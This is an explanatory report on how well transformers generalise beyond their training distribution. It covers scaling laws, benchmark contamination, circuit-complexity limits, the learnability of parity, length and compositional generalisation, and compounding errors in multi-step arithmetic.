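# How well transformers generalise, and whether better algorithms are now what machine learning lacks most

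## What are the two claims, and what terms do they rest on?

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, and almost every leading language model since has used it or a close variant. These models have improved very fast, largely as developers made them bigger and trained them on more text. Two claims about their limits have become common.

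The first claim is that transformers generalise poorly outside their training distribution. That is, they do well on inputs like those they were trained on and much worse on inputs that differ. The second is that algorithms, meaning the methods of learning, now limit progress more than computing power or data do. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, put the two together when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and that the field was going back to an age of research. The second claim needs its own argument, although people often treat it as a consequence of the first. More varied data might fix poor generalisation, and a field could lack good methods even if its models generalised perfectly.

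### How developers build and train a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, carries information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. It scores the current query against the keys of the current and earlier positions, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the current vector. The second part, a small feed-forward network, processes each vector separately and adds the result to that vector. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on Llama 3.1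 8B, a mid-sized Meta model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the network gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

The network's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. Many of the largest models use only some of their parameters at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, a gating function sends each token to a few of many "expert" sub-networks. Mixtral-8x7B, an example in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), has 47 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion for each token.

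Training starts with pretraining on next-token prediction. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a real text, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The loss, or error, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. The text needs no labels, so the method can use almost any text. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, reports pretraining its larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens.

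Developers then usually fine-tune the model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the result, as with a maths problem that has a known answer or a program that must pass tests. The model produces an attempt, a checker grades it, and training makes the steps of high-scoring attempts more likely. In the simple version that Sutskever described to Patel, the model may take hundreds of thousands of steps, and one grade at the end supplies the signal for all of them, so it learns nothing until it has finished. DeepSeek-AI trained separate specialist models this way for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists do.

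Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so the text works as a scratchpad. *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization* (Ito, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) cites theoretical work showing that this lets language models solve harder problems than they otherwise could. A result about a transformer that must answer immediately may therefore not apply to the same transformer when it can write intermediate steps first.

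### Inside and outside the training distribution

The training distribution is the range of inputs, with their frequencies, from which the training examples come. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, write it as

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x),

where x is an input and y the correct output. An in-distribution test draws new examples from the same p(x, y). An out-of-distribution test draws them from a different one, and the difference is a distribution shift. Under covariate shift the inputs change but the right answer to any given input does not, as when a model that trained on short sums faces long ones. Under label shift the same input gets a different answer: "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software and praise for mascara. Both can change together. The claim about transformers is mostly about covariate shift, since a model that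 had really learned the task would go on being right.

Some shifts only change how often things occur. *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (2024) defines tests of length and of new combinations so that they include inputs with zero probability under the training distribution. For example, if every training sum had at most ten digits, a twelve-digit sum would be such an input.

This is easy to check when researchers generate the training data themselves. It is very hard for a model trained on most public text, because outsiders rarely have the data and could not read it all if they did. Hupkes and colleagues use the label "assumed shift" for experiments in which researchers assume, without checking, that the test differs from the training data.

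Even a public corpus does not settle the matter. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are training items that would teach a model enough to solve a given test item, even if they are worded quite differently. The search covered all of the later-stage training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The MBPP result is perhaps unsurprising, since it includes stock exercises such as flattening a nested list, but the CodeForces result is harder to dismiss. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

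The team also measured how such duplicates affect scores by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and just as much on the half that the model had not trained on. Accuracy stayed flat on a related test built from detective stories, but that comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scores close to chance there. Still, a benchmark score can improve because the training data has expanded to cover the benchmark.

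The opposite mistake is to call an input out-of-distribution when it may not be. Suresh and colleagues put single-character typos into 5% of the words in questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small OpenAI reasoning model. These drops show that the models are brittle, but the internet is full of typos, so the questions are probably not outside either model's training distribution. The team accepts that true out-of-distribution sets are hard to define for such models, and for a cleaner test it trained a small transformer from scratch on children's stories without typos.

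### Three meanings of "poor generalisation"

People who say that transformers generalise poorly may have any of three different failures in mind.

**Longer or recombined inputs.** Length generalisation means performing correctly on inputs longer than any in training. Ito and colleagues distinguish two tests of this. A model may have to add two numbers with more digits than it saw in training, or it may have to add more numbers than it did in training. Adding more numbers changes the structure of the calculation, while adding longer numbers, in their scheme, changes only its contents. Compositional generalisation means performing correctly on new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model that has seen only a + b and a + c, with a always first, might have to evaluate b + a.

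**Unfamiliar tasks** are new kinds of problem, which may have no known parts to recombine. Patel asked Sutskever why a model that becomes superhuman at competitive programming does not automatically gain better taste and judgement as a programmer. Failures of this sort probably matter most to users, but they are also the hardest to demonstrate, because few people can search the training corpus to check whether a task is unfamiliar.

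**Low sample efficiency** means needing far more examples than a person does. It is separate from distribution shift, because a model could need a thousand times more practice than a person and afterwards handle every long or novel input correctly. But it is plausibly linked to generalisation. Hupkes and colleagues note that researchers treat efficiency as a correlate of generalisation, reasoning that a model that generalises well should learn faster and from less data.

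Evidence for one of these failures is not necessarily evidence for another. For instance, if a small network cannot add long numbers, we cannot infer from that how many examples a large network needs to learn chemistry.

### Training compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that go into training a model. A standard approximation, which Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, use for training that passes over the data once, is

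C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how each parameter should change. For mixture-of-experts models, *Hugging Carbon* (2026) counts only the parameters active for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion of those, so its pretraining took about 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Using its full 1.6 trillion parameters would give an answer about 33 times too high. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning and the extra cost of attention over long texts.

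A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, data or compute. For compute alone it has the form

L(C) = E + aC^(−b).

E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) identifies it with the entropy of natural text. Several next words are often possible, and even a perfect predictor cannot tell which will come. The second term is the reducible loss, and b sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. To fit such a curve, *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) keeps only the best run at each level of compute, so the curve describes the lowest loss reached at each level.

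Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the data behind Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study of how to divide compute between model size and text. One of their fits gives E ≈ 1.82 and b ≈ 0.178. Putting their constants into the formula, with the best split between parameters and tokens, gives these values:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Equivalent number of equally likely next tokens |
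|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.49 | 2.30 | 10.0 |
| 10²² | 0.32 | 2.14 | 8.5 |
| 10²³ | 0.21 | 2.03 | 7.6 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes roughly 50 times the compute. These figures are sensitive to the fit. Barkeshli and colleagues think the formula used here fits rather badly, and their preferred method gives b = 0.16, which means halving the loss takes about 76 times the compute.

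The loss in these formulas is usually measured in-distribution, on new text of the same kind as the training text. A smooth scaling law therefore doesn't show whether a model fails badly on unusual inputs.

### Algorithm, data, compute and the bottleneck

Progress in machine learning has three inputs. Compute is the number of operations available. Data is the material the model learns from, including its quality and variety. Algorithm covers the rest of the method: the architecture, the optimiser that adjusts the parameters, the objective and the training recipe. In practice developers change several at once. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a base model that matches DeepSeek-V4-Pro overall with 8 or 16 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion, and credits both the new design and better selection of training data. The result alone does not show how much each contributed.

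The bottleneck is the input that would speed up progress most if it were increased while the others stayed fixed. This depends on marginal returns, so we can't identify the bottleneck from past gains alone. Compute could have produced most of those gains without being the bottleneck now, or produced few of them and be the bottleneck now. The answer also depends on the unit used to measure each increase. Doubling compute is different from spending another billion dollars on it. Algorithmic progress has no obvious unit, but a new method can be measured by the compute it saves, called its compute-equivalent gain.

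With bottleneck defined this way, either claim can hold without the other. A small experiment in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) shows how the first could be true alone. In some training sets, particular tokens were tied to particular roles in a rule, and the test reversed the pairing. Models with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens failed when the tie in training had been complete, but models trained with a larger vocabulary passed however strong the tie was. More varied data fixed the failure without a new method. On a much larger scale, developers might keep adding tasks to the training distribution until little that users want lies outside it. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this as a valid objection to worrying about out-of-distribution performance, though they doubt that even perfect interpolation between known cases would amount to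 true generalisation.

The second claim could hold even if models handled every novel input as well as a familiar one, because developers with fixed data and compute could still gain a great deal from a better recipe. The baseline model in *EMO* (2026) makes a few changes to an older design, OLMoE, such as adding an expert that every token uses and moving normalisation (the step that keeps the vectors at a steady scale). After 1 trillion training tokens, it consistently beat OLMoE trained on 5 trillion from the same corpus. That comparison does not depend on how either model handles unfamiliar inputs. It shows a change of method outweighing a fivefold difference in training tokens, but a single comparison with an older recipe does not establish that algorithms are the bottleneck across the field.

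## What can a transformer compute and learn, and does a learned rule hold for longer inputs?

A transformer may get a long sum wrong because no setting of its weights gives the right answer, which is a limit on its expressivity. Or a suitable setting may exist that training did not find, which is a failure of learnability. The difference matters for the claim that transformers generalise poorly, because better data or a better training method may fix a failure to learn, while a limit on expressivity calls for a different network or a different way of using it.

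### What one pass can compute

A transformer produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all positions in parallel. A longer input therefore gets more parallel computation but no more sequential steps, and some simple procedures seem to need many sequential steps. For example, to find out whether a string of 1,000 bits has an odd number of 1s, a person would read from left to right and update a running answer 1,000 times. A transformer with 32 layers can't do that many updates one after another in a single pass, so it has to use a method with fewer sequential steps.

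Circuit theory makes this limit exact. A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output. Constant-depth threshold circuits, known as TC0, keep the same depth as the input grows, while their number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length. They include threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds some value. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) summarises a line of proofs that such circuits can simulate one pass of a transformer. Roughly, this works because attention computes weighted averages, and threshold circuits can do the necessary sums and divisions at constant depth. The proofs assume that the number of bits the transformer uses for each number grows only logarithmically with input length.

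One pass therefore can't solve any problem outside TC0. One such problem is to track five objects through a long series of shuffles and report their final order, assuming the standard conjecture that TC0 is smaller than a related class called NC1. Graph reachability (whether some path joins two points in a network) is also outside TC0 if a similar conjecture holds.

These bounds concern a single network that must be right at every input length. For any one length, a large enough network could store a table of answers, so the TC0 bound does not imply that a particular large model must fail on 50 shuffles. A transformer also cannot necessarily solve every problem in TC0, because the class is only an upper bound on what transformers can compute, and a rather high one.

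C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs translate directly into transformer weights, so writing a C-RASP program for a task proves that some transformer can do it. A program can carry information between positions only by counting how many positions so far satisfy a condition. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives a C-RASP program that checks whether brackets are balanced and nested at most four deep. At each position, the program subtracts the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones and checks that the result is between 0 and 4. At the end, it checks that the two counts are equal. In the transformer, each count becomes an attention head that attends equally to all positions so far and returns the fraction that satisfy the condition.

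Real attention can also look something up by giving most of its weight to the one earlier position whose content matches. C-RASP leaves this out. Altabaa and colleagues prove that, for one family of lookup tasks of size m, a C-RASP program must grow at least in proportion to 2^m/m, while a single ordinary attention head needs a width proportional only to m.

A transformer that writes intermediate steps can get past the limits of a single pass, because the number of passes can then grow with the input. To decide whether the bit string 1011 has an odd number of 1s, the model can write the running answers odd, odd, even, odd. Each pass only has to combine the last answer with one new bit. With enough written steps, a transformer can in theory carry out any computation. Writing the steps takes time, however, and the model must also learn to write useful ones.

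### Parity, majority and average sensitivity

Two tasks on strings of bits show that a function a transformer can compute may still be hard for it to learn. Parity is the task of deciding whether the number of 1s is odd, and majority is the task of deciding whether most of the bits are 1. Both lie in TC0. Transformers learn majority easily. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak built by hand a transformer that computes parity, but they could not get training to find that solution.

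Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the contrast by how much each answer depends on single bits. The average sensitivity of a yes-or-no function f on n bits is

as(f) = (1/2ⁿ) × Σ over all strings x of (the number of bits whose flip changes f(x)).

There are eight three-bit strings. For parity, flipping any bit changes the answer, so every string has three flips that change it, and the average is 3. For majority, no single flip changes the answer for 000 or 111, but two flips do for each of the other six strings. In 110, for example, flipping either 1 changes the answer and flipping the 0 does not. The average is (2 × 0 + 6 × 2)/8 = 1.5.

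The gap widens with length, because parity's sensitivity is n, the number of input bits, while majority's grows only with the square root of n. At 101 bits, the sensitivity is 101 for parity and about 8 for majority.

High sensitivity is a problem because attention averages over positions, so changing one bit among n moves the average by only about 1/n. The network must magnify that difference to change its answer. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector by its own spread, can do this when the spread is very small, but it also makes the answer depend heavily on tiny errors in the weights.

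Hahn and Rofin prove a version of this. They nudge all the weights by a small random amount and take the average squared change in the output, where the two possible answers are +1 and −1. For long inputs, this change is at least as(f)/n, minus a term that vanishes for wide networks. For parity, this lower bound is about 1 however small the nudge, as large a change as if the output had moved to 0, halfway between the answers. The weights that compute parity are therefore isolated points, and training has to land almost exactly on one. For majority, as(f)/n shrinks towards zero as inputs grow, so the theorem doesn't imply that the weights are isolated.

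In experiments at lengths from 4 to 30, this sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, while for majority it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. Training on parity at length 25 sometimes succeeded. In the 39 converged runs that Hahn and Rofin averaged, the loss fell to zero when the sharpness jumped. When they trained a model to write out the running parity, sharpness stayed low even at lengths around 300.

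Hahn and Rofin's theorem applies in the limit of very long inputs, and it covers networks whose positions can attend in both directions, while language models attend only backwards. It also describes the loss landscape without showing how training moves through it. A bias towards low sensitivity may often help, and Hahn and Rofin suggest that transformers generalise well to the extent that real data does not depend on every detail of the input.

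### Seven theories and one set of tasks

TC0, C-RASP and average sensitivity lead to different conclusions about parity, and other theories add further conflicts. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories on 19 tasks. They worked out whether each task is easy or hard under each theory, proving new results where the literature had none. Besides parity and majority, the tasks include looking up a given position, binary addition, tracking nested brackets and following links in a graph. The table shows how each theory classifies parity and majority, and how many of its classifications matched each line of experiments. Sensitivity applies to only some of the tasks.

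| Theory | Picture of a transformer | Parity | Majority | Same length as training | Longer than training | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each head reads exactly one position, looking backwards only | Hard | Hard | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | Constant-depth circuit without threshold gates | Hard | Hard | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | Constant-depth circuit with threshold gates | Easy | Easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
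| C-RASP | Program that counts over positions so far | Hard | Easy | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | Many computers exchanging messages in a few rounds | Easy | Easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | Narrow channel from earlier to later input | Easy | Hard | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | Sharpness of the solutions that training must find | Hard | Easy | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |

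In their first experiments, Altabaa and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers from scratch, each on one task at one input length from 8 to 256, with between 256 and 65,536 distinct examples. They tested each model on new inputs of the same length. They rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0%, and called a task easy if the best of five runs reached 90% at length 256.

In the second line of experiments, the team trained models on inputs of length 8 to 32 and tested them on lengths up to 256, using three model sizes and nine ways of marking position. In the third, they gave the tasks, described in words and with three solved examples, to five pretrained models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They switched reasoning off in the main test because all seven theories concern a single pass.

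No theory fits all the results. Small transformers learned majority and generalised to length 256, although it should be hard according to theories in which each head reads a fixed number of positions. They also learned to find the last earlier occurrence of the current symbol and report what came next, which should be hard under C-RASP because it needs a lookup. On this task, 5 of the 27 combinations of size and position marking generalised to length 256. Under TC0 and MPC, 17 of the 19 tasks should be easy, but the models failed to learn many of them.

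"Hard" verdicts were more reliable than "easy" ones. In the same-length experiment, 34 of the 40 "hard" verdicts across all seven theories matched the outcome, against 47 of the 83 "easy" ones. Part of this gap is due to the base rate, as 11 of the 19 tasks turned out hard. Another reason is that theorists typically call a task easy because they can construct suitable weights by hand or because no known bound rules it out, and neither means that training will find a solution.

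A task can also be correctly judged hard for the wrong reason. On parity with only 8 bits and 65,536 training examples, accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1% across the five runs, little better than chance. There are only 256 strings of 8 bits, so the training set must have repeated them many times. A network of that size could surely store 256 answers, so this looks like a failure of training, as Hahn and Rofin's account suggests, rather than a limit on what the network can express.

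But the result does not show that transformers can never fit parity. Altabaa and colleagues trained for 2,048 steps in each run at a constant learning rate, and some of Hahn and Rofin's networks, trained with other settings, fitted strings three times as long.

Several other failures also seemed to come from trouble in learning. Small transformers could not learn to say whether a given link appears in a list of links when training marked only the final answer right or wrong. They learned it at nearly every size once the question came before the list and training also marked whether each link was the right one. Results on binary addition improved with more data and varied widely from run to run, which also suggests trouble in learning.

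Without reasoning, the pretrained models reliably solved only two kinds of task at length 128, both of which involve checking whether a single item is in a list. They failed on majority, which a tiny specialised network learns. Predicting that every task is hard would have matched 15 of the 17 outcomes, more than any of the seven theories did, so the theories are of little use here. With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to length 128. It still failed on addition and brackets, but some of its addition answers ran out of space, and the bracket failure was probably due to that task's unusual answer format.

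All five models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. They also differ from the small networks in tokenisation, data and training, so results from either group cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

### Which rules carry over to longer inputs

Early results on length generalisation were discouraging. Nogueira and colleagues (2021) trained models of 50 million to 3 billion parameters to add 15-digit numbers, and none could add 20-digit numbers. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil and colleagues, 2022) found that even fine-tuned pretrained models struggled with simple algorithmic tasks on longer inputs. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang and colleagues, 2023) compared several architectures on formal tasks and found that transformers could not compute parity on strings longer than those in training. Recurrent networks, an older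 architecture that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, learn parity easily.

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), however, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on seven tasks, and the models handled longer inputs well on four of them. A model trained to count from one number to another over spans of up to 50 counted almost perfectly over spans of 100. Models trained to name the most frequent symbol in strings of at most 10 were right about half the time at length 60. Models also did well at sorting and at copying strings with no repeated symbols. On parity and addition, they did no better than chance once inputs were five tokens longer than in training, and they also failed to copy longer strings made of only two symbols.

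Zhou and colleagues explain this with a programming language called RASP-L, a restricted form of an older language that describes what transformer layers can do. A RASP-L program has no loops or branches. Each line either transforms every position separately or moves information between positions, as an attention layer does. Numbers have a fixed maximum size. A program can compare positions or move them one place forwards or back, but it can't do other arithmetic on them, such as finding the middle of the input.

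Their conjecture is that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if it meets three conditions after training fully on a task:

- a single transformer can solve the task at all lengths;
- someone can write that solution as a short RASP-L program;
- the training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it and then fails on longer inputs.

For example, to copy a string in which every symbol is different, the model only has to find the current symbol in the original and write the one after it. In a string built from only two distinct symbols, the current one occurs in many places, so the model has to track its exact position, and RASP-L has no short program for that.

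The conjecture is useful because it suggests how to change the way a problem is written. In ordinary addition, the model must match digits by position and write the leading digit before it has worked out the carries. Zhou and colleagues put a matching letter before each pair of corresponding digits and had the model write its answer backwards, starting with the units. Most models trained on more than about 40 digits then added 50-digit numbers correctly, even where the carry ran through every digit, as it does in 457 + 543.

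Addition with answers written in the usual order required more varied training data. Random sums rarely contain long chains of carries, so a model can do well in training without learning to handle them. When the training set contained chains of every length equally often, ordinary addition also generalised to longer numbers. On parity, a model that wrote a running answer after each 1 generalised from about 35 bits to 50. But writing out badly chosen steps made the most-frequent-symbol task harder, because no short program could produce those steps.

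This evidence supports a link between simple programs and length generalisation, but doesn't show that the link always holds. Zhou and colleagues call the conjecture a description of behaviour and do not claim that trained networks contain the program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) suggests that even a short solution may not be easy to find, because a large network starts out as a jumble of many computations. In the newer experiments, small transformers learned brackets nested at most four deep, which have the short C-RASP program described above, at every length they trained on. But no combination of size and position marking in Altabaa and colleagues' tests made the skill generalise to length 256. For tasks without a known RASP-L program, *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) changes the architecture instead, applying the same layers more times to harder inputs.

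### Positional encodings and diluted attention

Attention compares the contents of positions but does not take their order into account, except that in a language model a token cannot attend to later ones. Developers usually add a positional encoding, which marks where each token is. Some encodings add a vector for each absolute position, and others change the attention scores according to the distance between two tokens. If a model learns a separate vector for each position and never trains beyond position 50, the vector for position 51 is still random. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by packing several short examples into one long training text and shifting them, so that every position got some training.

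Whether a rule holds for longer inputs often depends on the positional encoding. Altabaa and colleagues tried nine schemes, and none worked for every task. With fixed wave-like encodings, transformers could still look up a given position in longer inputs, and with encodings of relative distance they could still find a symbol's last occurrence. The rule for brackets with no limit on nesting held only without a positional encoding, and then in only one of five runs of a single configuration. The team looked for the best result over 27 combinations, so a task marked "easy" for longer inputs is one that some small transformer can learn, though a typical one may not. Existing theory does not predict which encoding suits which task.

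Longer inputs also cause trouble for a model that has learned where to look. Attention weights sum to one, so every extra token takes a share. Suppose the token that matters scores 5 points higher than each of the others. Its weight among n tokens is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1),

which is 94% for 10 tokens, 60% for 100 and 13% for 1,000. The model must widen the gap in scores as inputs grow, and short examples give it little reason to learn that.

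Measurements in *Attend or Perish* (2025) fit this picture. After fine-tuning on adding two numbers of one to four digits, Llama 3.2 1B, a small pretrained model, had an accuracy of 97% at those lengths but below 2% on numbers of five to ten digits. The share of its attention on the tokens needed for each step also fell, from about 14% to 8%.

The loss of accuracy varied a lot between tasks. Accuracy on reversing a string fell from 96% to 54%, while accuracy on tracking two on-off switches through a list of commands stayed above 99%, even with lists up to ten times longer. Attention is probably not the whole explanation, since the rare errors on the switch task came with more attention to the right tokens. Pretraining clearly helped the model learn, but it did not make addition extend to longer inputs. The same architecture trained from scratch mostly failed even at the training lengths.

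### How long must the training examples be?

All these tests stop at some length, and a model might fail just beyond it. Theorists have therefore asked what training would guarantee a correct rule at every length. In 2025 Huang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner finds such a rule for tasks that have a C-RASP program, if it picks the simplest transformer that fits all inputs up to a sufficient length. The proof doesn't establish what that length is.

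Suppose we know that the true rule has a C-RASP program of at most a certain size. Yang and colleagues asked whether anyone could calculate a length N such that any two different rules within that size limit disagree on some string no longer than N. A learner that has seen the correct answers for all strings up to length N could then rule out every such rule but the right one.

Yang and colleagues prove that for programs with two or more layers, no algorithm can compute such an N. They show that a C-RASP program can encode an equation in whole numbers so that a string satisfies the program only if it spells out a solution. If N were computable, one could check every string up to that length to decide whether a given equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for every equation. The necessary length therefore grows faster than any computable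 function of program size.

The result also holds for transformers with at least two layers that do not round numbers inside attention. For transformers that round everything to a fixed number of bits, N is computable but can be exponential in the size of the network. Such a network could accept only strings with at least 2²⁰ copies of the letter a, so training on strings shorter than a million letters would never show it an accepted case. Rounding also makes these networks less expressive, since they cannot compute majority for inputs of every length.

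These theorems are about the worst case. They assume that the learner sees every string up to length N and fits them all perfectly. Real training provides less information, which makes the negative results stronger. But the theorems do not imply that ordinary rules need extremely long examples. An earlier result for one-layer programs shows that the length needed for majority is only about the square of the largest constant in the program. A model can also do well far beyond its training lengths without any guarantee, as Zhou and colleagues' counting model did. Yang and colleagues' results show that nobody can certify such success in general from the size of the rule alone.

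Real training sets contain only a sample of the possible strings, so both the number of strings and their length matter. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) treats the two together for networks that round all their numbers. Such a network behaves like a machine that can only move forward through a series of states, because later tokens can't remove anything that has already entered the input. A machine that compares the true rule with the learned one is also of this type. If its longest chain of moves has length at most C, and the two rules agree on all strings up to length C, then they agree on all strings.

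With N random training strings of length up to K from an alphabet of s letters, Henry and colleagues bound the error on any longer length by

error ≤ (s/(s − 1)) × B / (N × a(K)).

B grows with the size of the networks and with the confidence required. The term a(K) is the chance of at least C successes in K tries, each with probability 1/s. It stands for the chance that a random string is long enough to reveal the rule's final behaviour. If K is less than C, a(K) is zero and there is no guarantee however many examples the learner gets. If K equals C, a(K) is s^(−C), so the number of examples needed is multiplied by s^C. Raising K to s × C cuts that number by a factor of at least (s^C)/2. With two letters and C = 20, doubling the length of the examples cuts the number needed by a factor of more than 500,000.

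One of their test tasks, deciding whether a string contains every letter of a 15-letter alphabet, shows why. For strings shorter than 15 letters, the answer is always no. A random string of exactly 15 letters has about a 1 in 335,000 chance of containing them all, and a random string of 60 letters has about a 78% chance, so a model can learn more from a few long strings than from a great many short ones.

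Henry and colleagues found the same trade-off in ordinary training on this family of tasks and two others. They kept only the runs that fitted their training data perfectly and tested them on strings five times longer than the training ones. Rules that need a larger network to express needed longer examples and more of them, while the size of the network being trained made little difference.

The formula gives no usable figure for an actual language model. It assumes random strings, a rule that a small network can express exactly, no positional encodings, and an idealised learner instead of ordinary training. Its constants are also very large at normal numerical precision. For pretrained models, the formula is useful only for the qualitative point that a fixed number of training tokens may be more effective when the examples are longer.

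Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, examine how much computation a rule requires. They say that a transformer has captured a task if it stays accurate as problems grow, with only a small amount of extra training. That extra training can grow no faster than the logarithm of the problem size, which is enough to correct for attention being spread over more tokens but not to learn the task from scratch. They study transformers in the infinite-width limit, where the network could in principle represent any function, so any remaining limitation comes from training's bias towards some functions over others.

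They prove that, in that limit, a transformer can't capture a task whose computation grows faster than about the cube of the problem size. This bound drops to about the square if wide but finite networks behave like infinite ones, which they assume but do not prove.

In Davidovich and Ringel's experiments, transformers learned to sort, to find a short string inside a longer one, and to repeat what followed an earlier symbol. Several networks, some very deep, failed to learn shortest paths, maximum flow through a graph, and parsing with a formal grammar. The bound explains the failure on parsing but not the other two, which need little enough computation to fall within it, so something other than the amount of computation must have stopped the networks from learning them. The bound also does not apply to a model that writes out intermediate steps, such as those in a search for a path.

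## Can transformers recombine known parts and cope with altered versions of known tasks?

A model can also fail on inputs no longer than its training examples if they combine familiar operations in a new way or slightly change a familiar problem. Researchers have mostly studied recombination in small networks that they train themselves, and altered tasks in large commercial models. The experiments on small networks are easier to interpret, but they don't test the models people use.

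### Multiplication and compounding errors

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues argued that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching fragments of calculations from their training data, without learning the general procedure. They described each problem as a computation graph, with a node for each value and arrows to it from the values used to compute it. For 7 × 49, the graph starts with the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so the last digit is 3 and the carry is 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the carry gives 34, and putting the last digit after 34 gives 343. The graph's depth is the length of its longest path, and its width is roughly how many values the solver must keep track of at once. Longer numbers make the graph both deeper and wider.

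GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. A few worked examples in the prompt raised that to 92%. On the largest problems, up to five digits by five, accuracy was near zero even with examples. Dziri and colleagues saw the same decline on logic puzzles and on a task of picking numbers from a list.

They then fine-tuned GPT-3, an older model, on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out every step did not help with the larger problems, and neither did training it far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off, which cost $50,000 for a single run.

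Many wrong answers were partly right, and Dziri and colleagues could predict which parts. They measured how much some of the input digits X reveal about an output digit Y:

relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The last digits of two numbers completely determine the last digit of their product, so H(Y | X) is zero and the gain is 1. A middle digit depends on many input digits at once. The models did learn the easy relationships, such as the one for the last digit, and used them even when the rest of the answer was wrong.

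Dziri and colleagues also argued that errors compound. Suppose a solution takes n steps, and the model gets each step right with probability p as long as all the earlier ones were right. The chance of getting the first two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting all n right is

pⁿ.

With p = 0.99, the model succeeds on 90% of 10-step problems, 37% of 100-step problems and about 0.004% of 1,000-step problems.

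This calculation assumes that nobody corrects an error once the model has made it. A model that checks its work breaks that assumption. Suppose it notices a share c of its wrong steps, never rejects a correct one, and redoes every step it rejects. Each step then ends up correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

With p = 0.99 and c = 0.9, that is about 0.999, and success on 100-step problems rises from 37% to 90%. The formula pⁿ also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every problem. If a model made no errors on half of its problems and got 98% of steps right on the other half, it would still average 99% per step but would solve 57% of 100-step problems.

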